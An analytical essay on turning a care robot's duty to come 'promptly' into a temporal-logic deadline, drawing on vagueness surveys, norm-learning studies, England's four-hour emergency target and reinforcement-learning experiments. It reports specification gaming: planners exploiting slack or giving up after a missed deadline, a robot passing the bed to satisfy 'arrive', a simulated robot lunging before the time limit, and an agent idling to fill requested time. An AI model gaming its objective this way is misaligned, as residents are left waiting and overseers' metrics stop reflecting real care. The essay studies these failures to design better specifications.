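| 45 s | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 from everyone | 0.8 |
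| 60 s | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 from everyone | 0.6 |
| 90 s | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 from everyone | 0.4 |
| 120 s | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 from everyone | 0.2 |
| 150 s | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 from everyone | 0 |

Nobody could distinguish the two groups using the last column alone. If the first group had a hundred people with scattered limits, the steps in its average would shrink to about 0.01.

In the first group, a 60-second arrival fully satisfies three people and does not satisfy two at all, so each person needs a separate crisp deadline. In the second group, everyone finds the same arrival fairly prompt, so a fuzzy curve would describe each of them correctly.

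Kenneweg and colleagues, who designed the survey of "just" and "recently", have interpreted the same ratings in three ways, which shows how open the question is. When they published the survey in 2024, they described the ratings as graded membership, so a birthday three weeks ago could belong to "recently" to some degree. Their 2025 model follows Williamson instead, so its curve gives the probability that the expression applies. In their TRAVELER benchmark, also from 2025, they describe the results as the probability that somebody would use the expression at all, which depends on what speakers choose to say as well as on what is true.

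The average error of 0.20 doesn't settle the matter either. For a 60-second arrival, the best single prediction is far from the individual ratings in the first group above but matches them exactly in the second. However, the published figure averages over seven elapsed times, and nearly everyone probably agreed at some of them. So a moderate error could come from sharp limits in different places or from gradual curves that differ from person to person.

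### What ratings from individuals could show

To separate the two groups, a researcher would have to look at each person's ratings before averaging them. Some of these data already exist, because each participant in the 2024 survey rated four expressions at seven elapsed times for one event. If most participants jumped from a high rating to a low one between neighbouring times, that would support sharp limits but not prove them, because a steep slope could lie between, say, a day and a week, where nobody gave a rating. Cao and Schuster looked through the individual answers in their first experiment by hand and concluded that people seem to use different thresholds for "a bit" and "a while". The satisfaction curves that people drew for robot tasks could also help, but the published curves are medians.

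A better test for "promptly" would ask the same resident about many closely spaced delays, in random order, and repeat the questions on another day. If the resident's answers switch from "prompt" to "late" at 90 seconds on both days, the resident has something close to a sharp limit. If the answers stay at "fairly prompt" from 60 to 120 seconds on both days, the gradual description fits better. The resident may also give a firm yes or no every time but switch at 70 seconds on Monday and 110 on Thursday. Averaging the two days would then turn one person's sharp answers into a slope, just as averaging over people does.

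Even if the intermediate ratings turn out to be stable, a rating of 0.6 could be either a degree of truth or a probability. More ratings of single arrivals won't show which it is, but judgements of combined sentences might.

*An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences* (Cremers and Kalvelyte, 2024) came close to such a test. Each of 295 participants used sliders to rate how well an adjective such as "tall" applied to eight items, then rated sentences about several items at once, such as "All of the students are tall". The researchers used each person's first ratings to predict the second set with the minimum, product and Łukasiewicz versions of fuzzy "and". The minimum predicted best. The other two did worse than a constant guess of 0.5 on some kinds of sentence, including those that joined three items with "and".

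This looks like support for degrees of truth, but Cremers and Kalvelyte prove that a single unknown limit gives exactly the same predictions for these sentences. If 90 seconds falls within the limit, 60 seconds must too, so the probability that both arrivals were prompt equals the probability for the slower one, which is the minimum. They point to other sentences on which the two readings differ. With ratings of 0.6 for a 60-second arrival, 0.4 for a 90-second one and 0.6 for how quietly the robot came in, the predictions are:

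| Sentence | Degrees of truth | One unknown limit per word |
|---|---|---|
| The 60-second and the 90-second arrival were both prompt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The 90-second arrival was prompt and the 60-second one was not | 0.4 | 0 |
| The 60-second arrival was prompt and quiet | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| The 60-second arrival was prompt and not prompt | 0.4 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the limits for "prompt" and "quiet" are unrelated, so their probabilities multiply.

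The existing evidence is mixed, and all of it is about other words. People would surely reject the second sentence, since nobody thinks a slower arrival can be prompt when a faster one isn't, and that counts against simple degrees of truth. But Cremers and Kalvelyte cite two studies in which people found sentences like the fourth moderately acceptable for borderline cases, such as "Mary is tall and not tall" when Mary is of middling height. That is hard to explain with an unknown limit. Each side can attribute the examples that don't fit its view to what people are willing to say aloud, and Cremers and Kalvelyte consider the debate unsettled.

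A designer can leave this last dispute open for most purposes, because a degree of 0.6 and a probability of 0.6 lead to the same ranking of single arrivals. The earlier question, whether residents have sharp limits at different times or all have gradual ones, matters more in practice and is much easier to answer.

### Describing a delay and owing an arrival

"Just", "recently" and "a long time ago" place an event in the past, and "for a bit" and "for a while" describe how long something lasts. Of the words in these studies, "soon" is closest to "promptly" because it can refer to the future, but people usually use it to make predictions. If someone says "John will marry soon" and the wedding takes another year, the speaker was wrong, but John has broken no norm.

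Applying the findings to norms could therefore do harm. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder found that rarer acts get longer intervals. A resident presumably falls much less often than they ask for a newspaper, so a robot that scaled "promptly" by frequency would take longer to respond to a fall than to a newspaper request. Urgency should shorten the wait, but none of the models above has a term for it. The general finding that context changes the interval probably holds for "promptly" too, but the particular scales should not be reused.

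A suitable study would describe calls of different urgency, vary the delay in small steps, and ask each person whether the robot arrived promptly and whether it did what it should have done. The two answers could differ if, for example, the robot came late because it was helping somebody down the stairs.

Hospital and nursing-home research comes closest to the duty itself. In *Perspectives of staff nurses of the reasons for and the nature of patient-initiated call lights*, nurses at four US hospitals estimated that they took an average of 3.57 minutes to answer a call light on day shifts, 3.70 in the evening and 3.42 at night. These times are about 200 times as long as the one-second delay that people preferred in a talking robot, though both measure how long a response to a request takes. *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, which is based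 on observation, reports that nursing assistants took more than five minutes to respond about half the time, longer than the homes' administrators expected.

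## Whether recorded behaviour shows what a norm requires

Nursing assistants who answer half of their calls after more than five minutes may be following a lenient norm, or they may be breaking a strict one half the time. Their response times are consistent with both. Anyone who fits a time bound to records of care therefore has to decide how far people's conduct shows what they ought to do.

The case for relying on recorded behaviour is that people often follow patterns they can't put into words. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compares two ways of recovering a known pattern for placing objects. In one, a program inferred the pattern from participants' arrangements; in the other, the participants wrote it in a formal language. Across twelve results, the inferred patterns scored between 0.74 and 1 and the written ones between 0 and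 0.86. But these participants were arranging objects for an experiment about patterns. A carer who answers a call is only trying to get there, perhaps at the end of a double shift, so the time they take may not show what "promptly" requires.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) argues against relying on observation alone, because much of what people do is habit or preference. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm.

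### What people do and what they approve of

The psychology paper *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. An observer can confuse the two, which usually coincide because people mostly do what they approve of. "When a resident calls, come promptly" is an injunctive norm, while a log of arrivals is evidence of a descriptive norm.

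Cialdini and colleagues studied littering, which most people disapprove of, and showed that what people do can differ from what they approve of. They left handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital car park and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. The researchers had either cleaned the floor beforehand or covered it with litter. On the way to the car, each driver met a member of the research team, who either walked past or dropped a handbill to draw attention to the floor.

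| Drivers who littered | Clean floor | Littered floor |
|---|---|---|
| Team member walked past | 14% | 32% |
| Team member dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

Overall, 11% of drivers littered when the floor was clean and 41% when it was covered in litter. Their views on littering presumably did not depend on the state of the floor. Yet a robot that saw only the bottom right-hand case would have learned that most people litter. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* reports that when researchers drew attention to the disapproval of littering, people littered less, even in places that were already littered.

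Carers may influence one another in the same way. If a new carer takes five minutes because everyone else on the ward does, the log has another slow arrival but no new evidence that five minutes is acceptable, so such arrivals can't be counted as independent opinions.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as an instruction that enough people in a community both follow and demand that others follow. Neither condition can replace the other, because people sometimes keep demanding something after compliance has declined. Conduct therefore matters under this definition. If no carer had ever come within two minutes, "come within two minutes" would not be a norm of the home, although a resident could fairly say that it ought to be.

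### A lapse and an untested limit

In the earlier log, carers answered five calls after 20, 35, 40, 50 and 90 seconds, so the tight bound was 90 seconds. Suppose a sixth call comes at three in the morning, when the carer has fallen asleep, and the resident waits 300 seconds. The tight bound rises to 300 seconds. Everyone, including the carer, may agree that this was a lapse, but the fitted formula counts it as compliance and allows the robot 300 seconds for every call, day or night. Later arrivals can't lower the bound, however quick they are, because it is always the longest wait in the log.

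The fitted bound can also be too strict, even if carers never lapse. Suppose carers answer the next thousand calls within 90 seconds, because the corridor is short and they set off at once. The tight bound stays at 90 seconds. Residents might be content to wait 150 seconds, but no carer has ever taken that long, so the log doesn't show how they would react. If so, a robot that arrived after 120 seconds would break the fitted norm even though residents were content with the wait.

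Both errors occur because the method learns only from positive examples, which are recordings it must treat as compliant. It can't reject the 300-second wait, and it has no example of an unacceptable wait from which to infer that 150 seconds would still be acceptable. This is less of a problem in experimental science, one of the uses Asarin and colleagues had in mind. A biologist who wants a short description of how cells behave can treat every accurate recording as a positive example, because cells can't break a rule.

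A thousand quick arrivals are evidence of a short limit only if carers use all the time the norm allows. If they always set off at once, their times would be the same under a limit of 90 seconds, 150 or 600. Suppose instead that the limit were 150 seconds and arrival times fell evenly between 0 and 150. The chance of five arrivals all coming within 90 seconds would then be (90/150)⁵, or about 8%. For twenty arrivals it would be about 1 in 27,000, so if all twenty did come within 90 seconds, the limit would have to be close to 90.

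How carers behave on the way can be more informative than when they arrive. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that people are more likely to be following a norm when they act to their own disadvantage or for the benefit of others. Carers who leave their dinner and run to every call probably believe that somebody requires them to hurry. Their behaviour is evidence of a demanding norm, but it doesn't show what the time limit is.

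### Ignoring the slowest arrivals

A designer can set the bound at a percentile of the recorded waits instead of the longest wait, so that one night of unusually long waits does not determine it. *Video2STL* uses a percentile in this way for robot tasks.

| Rule for setting k | Five original waits | With the 300-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait | 90 s | 300 s |
| 95th percentile | 82 s | 247.5 s |
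| 80th percentile | 58 s | 90 s |
| Median | 40 s | 45 s |

With so few calls, the 95th percentile hardly helps. The 80th percentile was 58 seconds before the lapse, when no one had done anything wrong, and reached the intended 90 seconds only after it. In a log of a thousand calls, a single lapse would have almost no effect on either percentile.

Choosing the 95th percentile as the bound assumes that about one arrival in twenty breaks the norm, and that these are the slowest arrivals. Some arrivals will therefore count as late even if every carer always complies. If half of all calls take more than five minutes, as in the nursing homes mentioned earlier, the bound will be more than five minutes even if everyone there considers such waits too long. A percentile also can't account for the residents who would accept 150 seconds, because it can't set the bound above the longest recorded wait.

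Some methods for learning whole formulas make a similar allowance. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, describe a method that looks for a formula consistent with most of the labelled examples instead of all. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, let the user set the share of examples that the formula may get wrong. They also allow for faulty recordings. For example, a bedside sensor might fail to record that the carer arrived after 40 seconds. Their program considers every trace that differs from the recording in at most a chosen number of entries, and it accepts a formula if at least one of these traces fits.

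On faulty recordings, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than an earlier method did, but it would be risky for deadlines. If the log notes every second whether a carer is at the bedside, changing one entry can turn a 300-second wait into a 40-second one. Allowing a single error anywhere would therefore excuse every delay. The designer would have to allow only errors that the sensor is likely to make.

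### Labelling arrivals as acceptable or too late

Labelling the waits corrects for the lapse without assuming how often carers are late. If a nurse marks the 300-second wait "too late" and the other five "acceptable", k must be at least 90 and less than 300. That range still includes both 90 and 150, because the nurse can't label arrivals that never happened. The nurse could judge a 150-second wait from a made-up case, like those of Roy and Huang, without anyone having to wait that long.

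As Roy and Huang point out, a label shows whether somebody found a case acceptable, but not why. If the carer was late because another resident was choking, the nurse might mark the 300-second wait "acceptable", and k would rise to 300 for every call. An exception for emergencies would be better. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a program that learns exceptions to rules about property. People tell the robot whether an action is allowed on a particular object, and the program generalises from these cases. When somebody allows an action that a rule forbids, the program looks for a narrow exception that covers the new case and as few forbidden ones as possible. It could learn an exception for late arrivals in the same way, but only if the log recorded the emergency.

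In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle describe their method as learning from observation, and suggest that a person who is quiet in a library endorses a norm of being quiet there. That treats a descriptive norm (what people do) as an injunctive one (what people approve of). Their test, however, used survey answers instead of observed behaviour. Participants looked at pictures of places and judged whether actions such as talking were permitted there, which is direct evidence of what people approve of.

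The same test shows how a program can go wrong when it is unsure which situation it is in. About 42% of participants thought talking was permitted in the library, and all of them thought so for the boardroom. The program expresses its support for each norm as an interval. A simulated agent that always knew which room it was in settled on 0.27 to 0.64 for talking in the library. Another agent was unsure near the boardroom door and used what it saw there as evidence about both rooms. It settled on 0.57 to 0.78, a narrower interval that excludes 0.42. A care robot that sometimes mistook a fall for a newspaper request could likewise become more confident in a wrong bound.

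### Choosing a margin

Labels narrow the range of values for a time bound, but somebody still has to choose between the tightest value and a safer one deep inside the validity domain. When the formula describes a machine, a loose bound mainly makes the description less precise. When it states a norm, a loose bound makes residents wait longer, and a tight one exposes carers to blame for arrivals that nobody minded.

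Without labels, the validity domain has no upper end, so a value "deep inside" it could be 150 seconds or an hour. Once a nurse has marked 300 seconds "too late", the value farthest from both ends is 195 seconds. Choosing that value assumes that excusing a late arrival is as bad as condemning an acceptable one.

A home that disagrees can use different weights. Suppose the true limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 90 and 300 seconds, and each second of wrongly excused lateness is three times as bad as each second of wrongly condemned delay. Setting the limit at 142.5 seconds, a quarter of the way along the range, then minimises the expected harm. The home could also use two limits, so that the robot aims to arrive within 90 seconds but a monitor reports a violation only after 150.

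### Learning from complaints and sanctions

Complaints could provide labels without extra work for the nurses. They are a kind of sanction, which *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines as an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. Sanctions also inform bystanders, so a robot could learn from hearing a resident scold a carer. But it would first have to learn what counts as disapproval, which is a matter of convention. If it took "no hurry, I've only been here all night" literally, it would wrongly learn that the delay was acceptable.

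A complaint after 300 seconds shows that the limit is below 300 seconds, but not how far below. A resident who presses the button again after 140 seconds may be running out of patience, or may only be checking that the button works. Silence is harder to interpret. The robot in the study by Tan and colleagues assumes that any action is allowed unless somebody has forbidden it. That assumption, applied to waiting times, would make every delay acceptable until someone objected, so residents who can't speak or don't want to be a nuisance might wait longest.

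Complaints are also scarce where the norm works well. In the home where carers always come within 90 seconds, nobody has a late arrival to complain about, and people rarely praise ordinary compliance. To learn from complaints whether 150 seconds is acceptable, the robot would have to make somebody wait that long. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* warns against letting robots experiment on people in this way.

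*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models learn when sanctions are immediate and unmistakable. Its motivating example is a robot that must learn the unwritten rules of a care home's common room. In the experiments, a model controls a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café, where everyone must follow a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as leaving by the left door. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red X for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

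Claude Opus 5, the best of the models tested, succeeded in 55.3% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in finding out the rule. The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly anything from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep away from members of other groups. It observed 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this rule, but dropped the rule only after a sanction for its own move. A care robot that learned this way would have to keep residents waiting too long before it learned how quickly it must respond. Human participants, by contrast, mostly reported relying on watching others, or on both watching and their own mistakes.

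GPT-5.6 Sol was better at telling a norm from a habit. Li and colleagues took eight rules that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that was unrelated to the rule and carried no sanctions. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the rule. This suggests that sanctions can provide information about approval that conduct alone does not, at least when every violation brings a sanction.

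### The lack of evidence about deadlines

None of these norm-learning studies concerns how soon somebody has to respond. Sarathy and colleagues, and Ayub and Wagner with their Pepper robot, study which actions a place permits. Tan and colleagues study what a robot may do with people's belongings. Fahim and colleagues, and Roy and Huang, use logics that have no numerical time bounds. *Video2STL* does fit time bounds, but it doesn't check whether anyone approved of the timing.

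A few of the 50 rules in *NormGym* concern timing, such as moving only on even-numbered turns or never moving on three turns in a row. An agent breaks these rules by moving, so a sanction right after the move can show which move was wrong. If an agent fails to arrive by a deadline, however, the sanction comes only when time runs out, which may be long after the delay began.

Li and colleagues could probably add a deadline to their tests, because some of their rules already depend on the clock or on what an agent did earlier. Suppose the hidden rule required an agent to reach the counter within twelve turns of a call. A newcomer who saw others arrive after five, seven and nine turns would not know whether ten was too late.

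## Whether a fixed deadline distorts the norm

Suppose the home solves the problem of evidence and everyone agrees that a prompt arrival takes at most 60 seconds. Writing that agreement as G(call → F[0,60] arrive) can still change how the robot behaves. Arrivals after 10 and 59 seconds satisfy the formula equally well, so a robot that plans only to satisfy it has no reason to come sooner. An arrival after 61 seconds violates the formula as completely as one after an hour, so once such a robot is going to miss the deadline, it has no reason to keep hurrying, or to come at all.

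The table scores four arrivals under the deadline and under two curves:

| Arrival after | 10 s | 59 s | 61 s | 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-second deadline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full credit to 45 s, falling to 0 at 120 s | 1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Value halving every minute | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.001 |

Both curves remove the sudden drop at 60 seconds, since arriving at 61 seconds instead of 59 now lowers the score by less than 0.03. The sloping curve is still flat up to 45 seconds, so a robot whose trip takes 30 seconds loses nothing by waiting 15 seconds before it starts. It is flat again after 120 seconds. The halving curve always rewards an earlier arrival, but by ten minutes the reward is tiny. Arriving at 540 seconds instead of 600 raises the score from 0.001 to 0.002.

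A flat stretch matters because the robot has other things to do. Suppose the trip to the bedside takes 40 seconds and the robot needs another 19 to finish dusting a shelf. If it finishes first, it arrives after 59 seconds and the formula is still true, so the slightest reward for dusting is enough to make it delay the trip. If the lift then breaks down and the robot can no longer arrive within 60 seconds, the formula is false however late it arrives, so the robot again puts dusting first, with no limit on how long the resident waits.

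### Four hours in English emergency departments

The best evidence on how people behave under a fixed deadline comes from hospitals. In 2004 the British government began requiring emergency departments in England to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, and in 2010 it lowered the share to 95%. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who stayed longer than four hours, while it earned about $140 for treating an average patient.

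In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found that the number of patients leaving spikes sharply just before four hours. They attribute this to the target, and data from a major US hospital show no similar spike.

The researchers had no systematic records from before the policy, so they estimated what would have happened without the target. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left within three hours or after 6 hours 40 minutes, and extended it across the times in between. The difference between this curve and the real numbers is their estimate of the target's effect on waiting times. They used a similar method for treatment and deaths, correcting for the fact that patients who stay longer tend to be sicker.

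| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department, for patients in the affected range | 21 minutes shorter |
| Time in the department, for patients moved from over four hours to under | 59 minutes shorter |
| Chance of admission to a ward | up 4.6 percentage points |
| Cost over 30 days | up about 5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | down 0.4 percentage points, or 14% |
| Deaths within a year | down 3.1% |

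The version published in a journal, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), keeps the 21 minutes and the 14%.

The target distorted medical decisions. Admission to a ward stops the clock, and the extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or days spent in hospital, so Gruber and colleagues think many were placeholders, made to stop the clock. Staff also shifted their effort towards patients who were about to pass four hours. When the department had many such patients, new arrivals with an expected stay of three to four hours waited longer.

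Yet fewer patients died, apparently because they waited less. Deaths fell more for diagnoses where waiting times fell more, even though the target raised admissions about equally across diagnoses. When the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions than on other days but saved about as many lives. Mortality fell most among patients with conditions for which fast treatment is known to help, such as sepsis and stroke, while deaths from cancer did not change significantly. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect.

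Staff could have produced the spike by speeding up patients who would otherwise have left after five hours, or by holding back patients who could have left after three and a half, so the spike alone does not prove that there was slack. The method largely assumes that staff sped patients up, because it sets the upper end of the affected range so that the surplus of patients before four hours equals the shortage after. If staff had delayed patients who would have left within three hours, the estimated saving would be too large, but several checks showed little sign of such delays. The 21-minute average is a net figure, so it should already account for any holding back during the fourth hour, but it does not show how much there was.

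There is less evidence about the cliff. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes research on more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018. The risk of death within 30 days rose for patients who waited more than five hours for a bed, with one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission took six to eight hours. A sixth hour of waiting therefore seems to matter to a patient, but under the four-hour target it is no worse a failure than a five-hour wait. The research doesn't show whether staff neglected patients who had passed the four-hour limit, and Gruber and colleagues' estimates of the effects on treatment and mortality cover only patients who left before it.

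Other studies agree more about waiting times than about patients' health. The review *Emergency department crowding* summarises a 2011 study by Mason of 735,588 visits to 15 hospitals, in which the share of patients leaving within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3% over four years. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?* reports that studies consistently found shorter waits but that researchers still dispute the effect on clinical outcomes. New Zealand has a six-hour target. *New Zealand's emergency department target* (Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues, 2017) cites research suggesting that hospitals can meet such targets without shortening stays overall.

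*Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* recounts that critics also accused hospitals of gaming and cheating. Gruber and colleagues looked for false records by examining the last digit of each waiting time. If staff record times truthfully, the digits 0 to 9 should be about equally common, and the departures from this pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of visits. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, though only a little more cheating would have let them meet it.

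For the care robot, the study's main limitation is that it only compares a crisp deadline with no deadline, which is roughly F[0,k] against plain "eventually". The deadline did well despite the distortions. No hospital in the study had a graded penalty for lateness, so the results do not show whether such a penalty would have saved more lives.

### How far a robot's planner resembles a hospital

A robot can meet a deadline without helping anyone, much as a hospital can. If "arrive" means being less than a metre from the resident, a robot could satisfy the formula by driving past the bed after 59 seconds and carrying on down the corridor. A designer can prevent this by also requiring the robot to stay, but has to think of it in advance. The hospital managers' use of admissions suggests that people under pressure find such gaps quickly, and a program that searches through thousands of plans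 probably would too.

Nurses and doctors want their patients to live whatever the target is, and Gruber and colleagues rely on this when they argue that staff would not delay a patient with a knife wound to improve the figures. A planner has no such motive unless the designer writes one into its objective, so if F[0,60] is the whole objective, nothing makes the robot act sooner than the deadline requires.

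The robot's formula is also stricter than the hospital's target, which allowed 5% of patients to stay longer. One late arrival makes the formula permanently false, which leaves a planner that uses only the formula's truth value with no basis for choosing between actions. In practice, a designer would probably have the planner score plans by how many calls the robot answers in time, but then the robot, like the hospital, would put some people's deadlines ahead of others' needs.

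Suppose Ada has already waited 70 seconds when Ben calls. Every trip, including the one between their rooms, takes 40 seconds, and for simplicity, helping takes no time.

| | Ada first | Ben first | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's wait and Ben's wait | 110 s and 80 s | 150 s and 40 s | |
| Calls answered within 60 s | 0 | 1 | Ben first |
| Sum of values that halve every minute | 0.68 | 0.81 | Ben first |
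| Mean wait | 95 s | 95 s | equal |
| Sum of squared waits (in minutes) | 5.1 | 6.7 | Ada first |

Counting deadlines sends the robot to Ben, because Ada's deadline has already passed. If new calls keep coming in, Ada may wait all evening. The halving curve also sends the robot to Ben, because most of the value of reaching Ada has already gone and leaving her longer loses less. A curve can therefore remove the sudden drop at the deadline and still put the people who have waited longest last. (Comparing the plans by their lowest value instead of the sum would favour Ada, at 0.28 to 0.18.) Squaring the waits favours her because each further minute then adds more to the total than the one before.

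### Agents that learn under a time limit

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, shows how an agent behaves when only the reward matters. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues gave agents simple tasks with a fixed number of steps and varied whether the agents could see how much time remained.

In one task, an agent gets 1 point for jumping from a safe place to another place, where it loses a point on every further step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, which an agent can learn only if it knows how much time remains. The researchers designed the task to reward waiting, so it shows that an agent can learn to delay until the last possible step when the score rewards that, but not that agents tend to delay without such a reward.

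Another task led one agent to do something like giving up. Each agent had three steps to reach one of two goals on a grid and lost a point for every move. The agent that could observe the time went to the nearest goal if it was close enough and otherwise stayed where it was. That is sensible in a game that ends after three steps, but a resident in a care home would still be waiting after the deadline.

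Time limits also affect how much risk an agent takes. In a third task, a car in a slow queue must reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting in the queue moves it forward 50% of the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better, at 80% to 50%. With two steps left, it is slightly better to wait first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking at once. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent that saw the remaining time learned to adjust in this way. A care robot with five seconds left before its deadline would have the same incentive to take a corner too fast. In another of their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit to gain distance, since falling over afterwards carried no penalty.

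Language models can learn to use up their time as well, if the reward encourages it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a model to solve problems within a time limit. It received no reward for a late answer. For a correct answer on time, the reward included a bonus that grew with the share of the limit used, t/T:

U = sin(π/2 × t/T)

The bonus is 0.71 at half the limit, 0.99 at nine tenths and 1 at the limit itself, after which it drops sharply. Ma and colleagues wanted the model to think for longer when it had time, because this often improves an answer. After training, its reasoning grew longer as the limit grew, and when they cut the usual time by a quarter, it finished 53% of a set of competition mathematics problems on time, up from 30%. The model could still finish early. In one example, it had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder and finished in 1.36.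 A reward of this shape would be a mistake for a robot travelling to a resident's bedside, because the resident gains nothing from a longer journey.

A stated duration can have a similar effect even without any special training. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told AI agents to work on a task "for a full" N minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, but in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish the task and then idled. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 hit the requested time in only 4% of runs. When the requested time was 16 times as long, it worked only 1.9 times as long, so it mostly took as long as the task needed. These agents were given a duration, not a deadline, and an agent told to finish *within* an hour might behave quite differently.

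A deadline can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent notices it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested language models in negotiations. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in seconds, they often did much better if each turn came with a reminder of the time left. A robot that follows F[0,k] needs to track the time left to comply, but this also lets it delay acting until near the deadline.

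None of these experiments trained a robot on a formula such as F[0,60], gave it something else worth doing, and recorded when it arrived. Such an experiment would test slack directly and seems easy enough to run in simulation.

### When lateness really is all or nothing

Sometimes an action really does lose all its value at a fixed time, and a formula with a fixed deadline describes this accurately. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, simulated an automated laboratory in which a language model decides whether to accept or reject a sample before the next step starts at a fixed time. If the answer comes late, the laboratory rejects the sample, and the answer is worthless however good it was.

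Across 1,200 decisions with a limit of 2.1 seconds, Claude Haiku 5.5's most valuable answers were those with the longest reasoning, and none of them arrived in time. Its late answers would have been worth about 0.25 points more than automatic rejection, while its on-time answers were worth only about 0.05 points more.

This makes ordinary performance figures wrong. Suppose half of all answers arrive on time and the average answer is worth 0.2. Multiplying the two gives an apparent benefit of 0.1 per decision. But if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the real benefit is half of 0.05, or 0.025.

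The care home could make the same mistake. A resident who has fallen may need a hoist, and the robot may take 90 seconds to bring it. Under F[0,60] that visit scores 0, while arriving after 50 seconds with nothing useful scores 1. A home that reported only the share of calls answered in time and the average quality of help would not see that its slowest visits were its most valuable. Unlike the laboratory, the home doesn't have to discard what arrives late. The resident still needs the hoist at 90 seconds, so the sudden drop in value at 60 seconds comes only from the formula.

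### What a crisp deadline is good for

Before the robot is installed, a program can check whether a model of it satisfies F[0,60] and, if not, produce an example of a call that the robot would answer late. A resident can understand "within a minute" without seeing a graph, and can show that an arrival was late using a clock and the robot's log. To complain about a score of 0.49, the resident would have to dispute the shape of the curve, probably with the company that drew it.

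An auditor can also count breaches and compare months or homes. A fixed limit makes some of the distortions it causes easier to find. Researchers knew where to look for the effects of the four-hour target because the spike was at four hours, and they could estimate them without data from before the policy. If hospitals had instead lost a little money for every minute of every visit, staff could have changed their behaviour just as much without leaving such an obvious sign in the data.

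A defender could also argue that most of the trouble comes from using the deadline as the robot's goal rather than as a test. The planner could try to keep all waits short, while a separate monitor checks whether any arrival took more than 60 seconds. The slack in the deadline would then do no harm, because the planner wouldn't use the deadline.

I find no flaw in the logic of this reply, but it may not survive contact with the market.

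A manufacturer that has to pass the monitor's test will tune its planner to pass it, much as hospital managers reorganised their departments around the four-hour target. Separating the test from the goal therefore works best when the planner's builders have another reason to keep waits short.

### Repairing the deadline

The simplest fix is to penalize delay within the limit. In *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) consider a rule that an airbag must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Ordinary STL cannot distinguish an airbag that opens after 1 millisecond from one that opens after 9.99. They add an averaged "eventually", which checks at every moment of the interval whether the event has happened yet and averages the results. The airbag then scores 0.9 if it opens after 1 millisecond and 0.001 if it opens after 9.99.

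This removes the slack, but it treats an arrival just inside the limit as barely better than a failure. For deadlines where that is too harsh, Akazaki and Hasuo combine the ordinary operator with the averaged one. For the care robot, with F̄ for the averaged operator, the formula could be

F[0,45] arrive ∨ F̄[45,120] arrive

This gives full credit up to 45 seconds and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 120, exactly like the sloping curve in the first table. It also brings back that curve's slack. These operators were developed to help programs search for faults in models of cars, and they made the search several times faster on some test problems.

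Another approach rewards the robot for having time to spare. The temporal robustness of a trace is the longest it can be delayed and still satisfy the formula. Under a 60-second deadline, a robot that arrives after 10 seconds has 50 seconds to spare, and one that arrives after 59 has one. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated warehouse robot to reach a storage area on a six-by-six grid and stay there briefly, with at least two steps to spare. It learned to take the shortest path, succeeded in about 97% of runs and had almost nine steps to spare on average.

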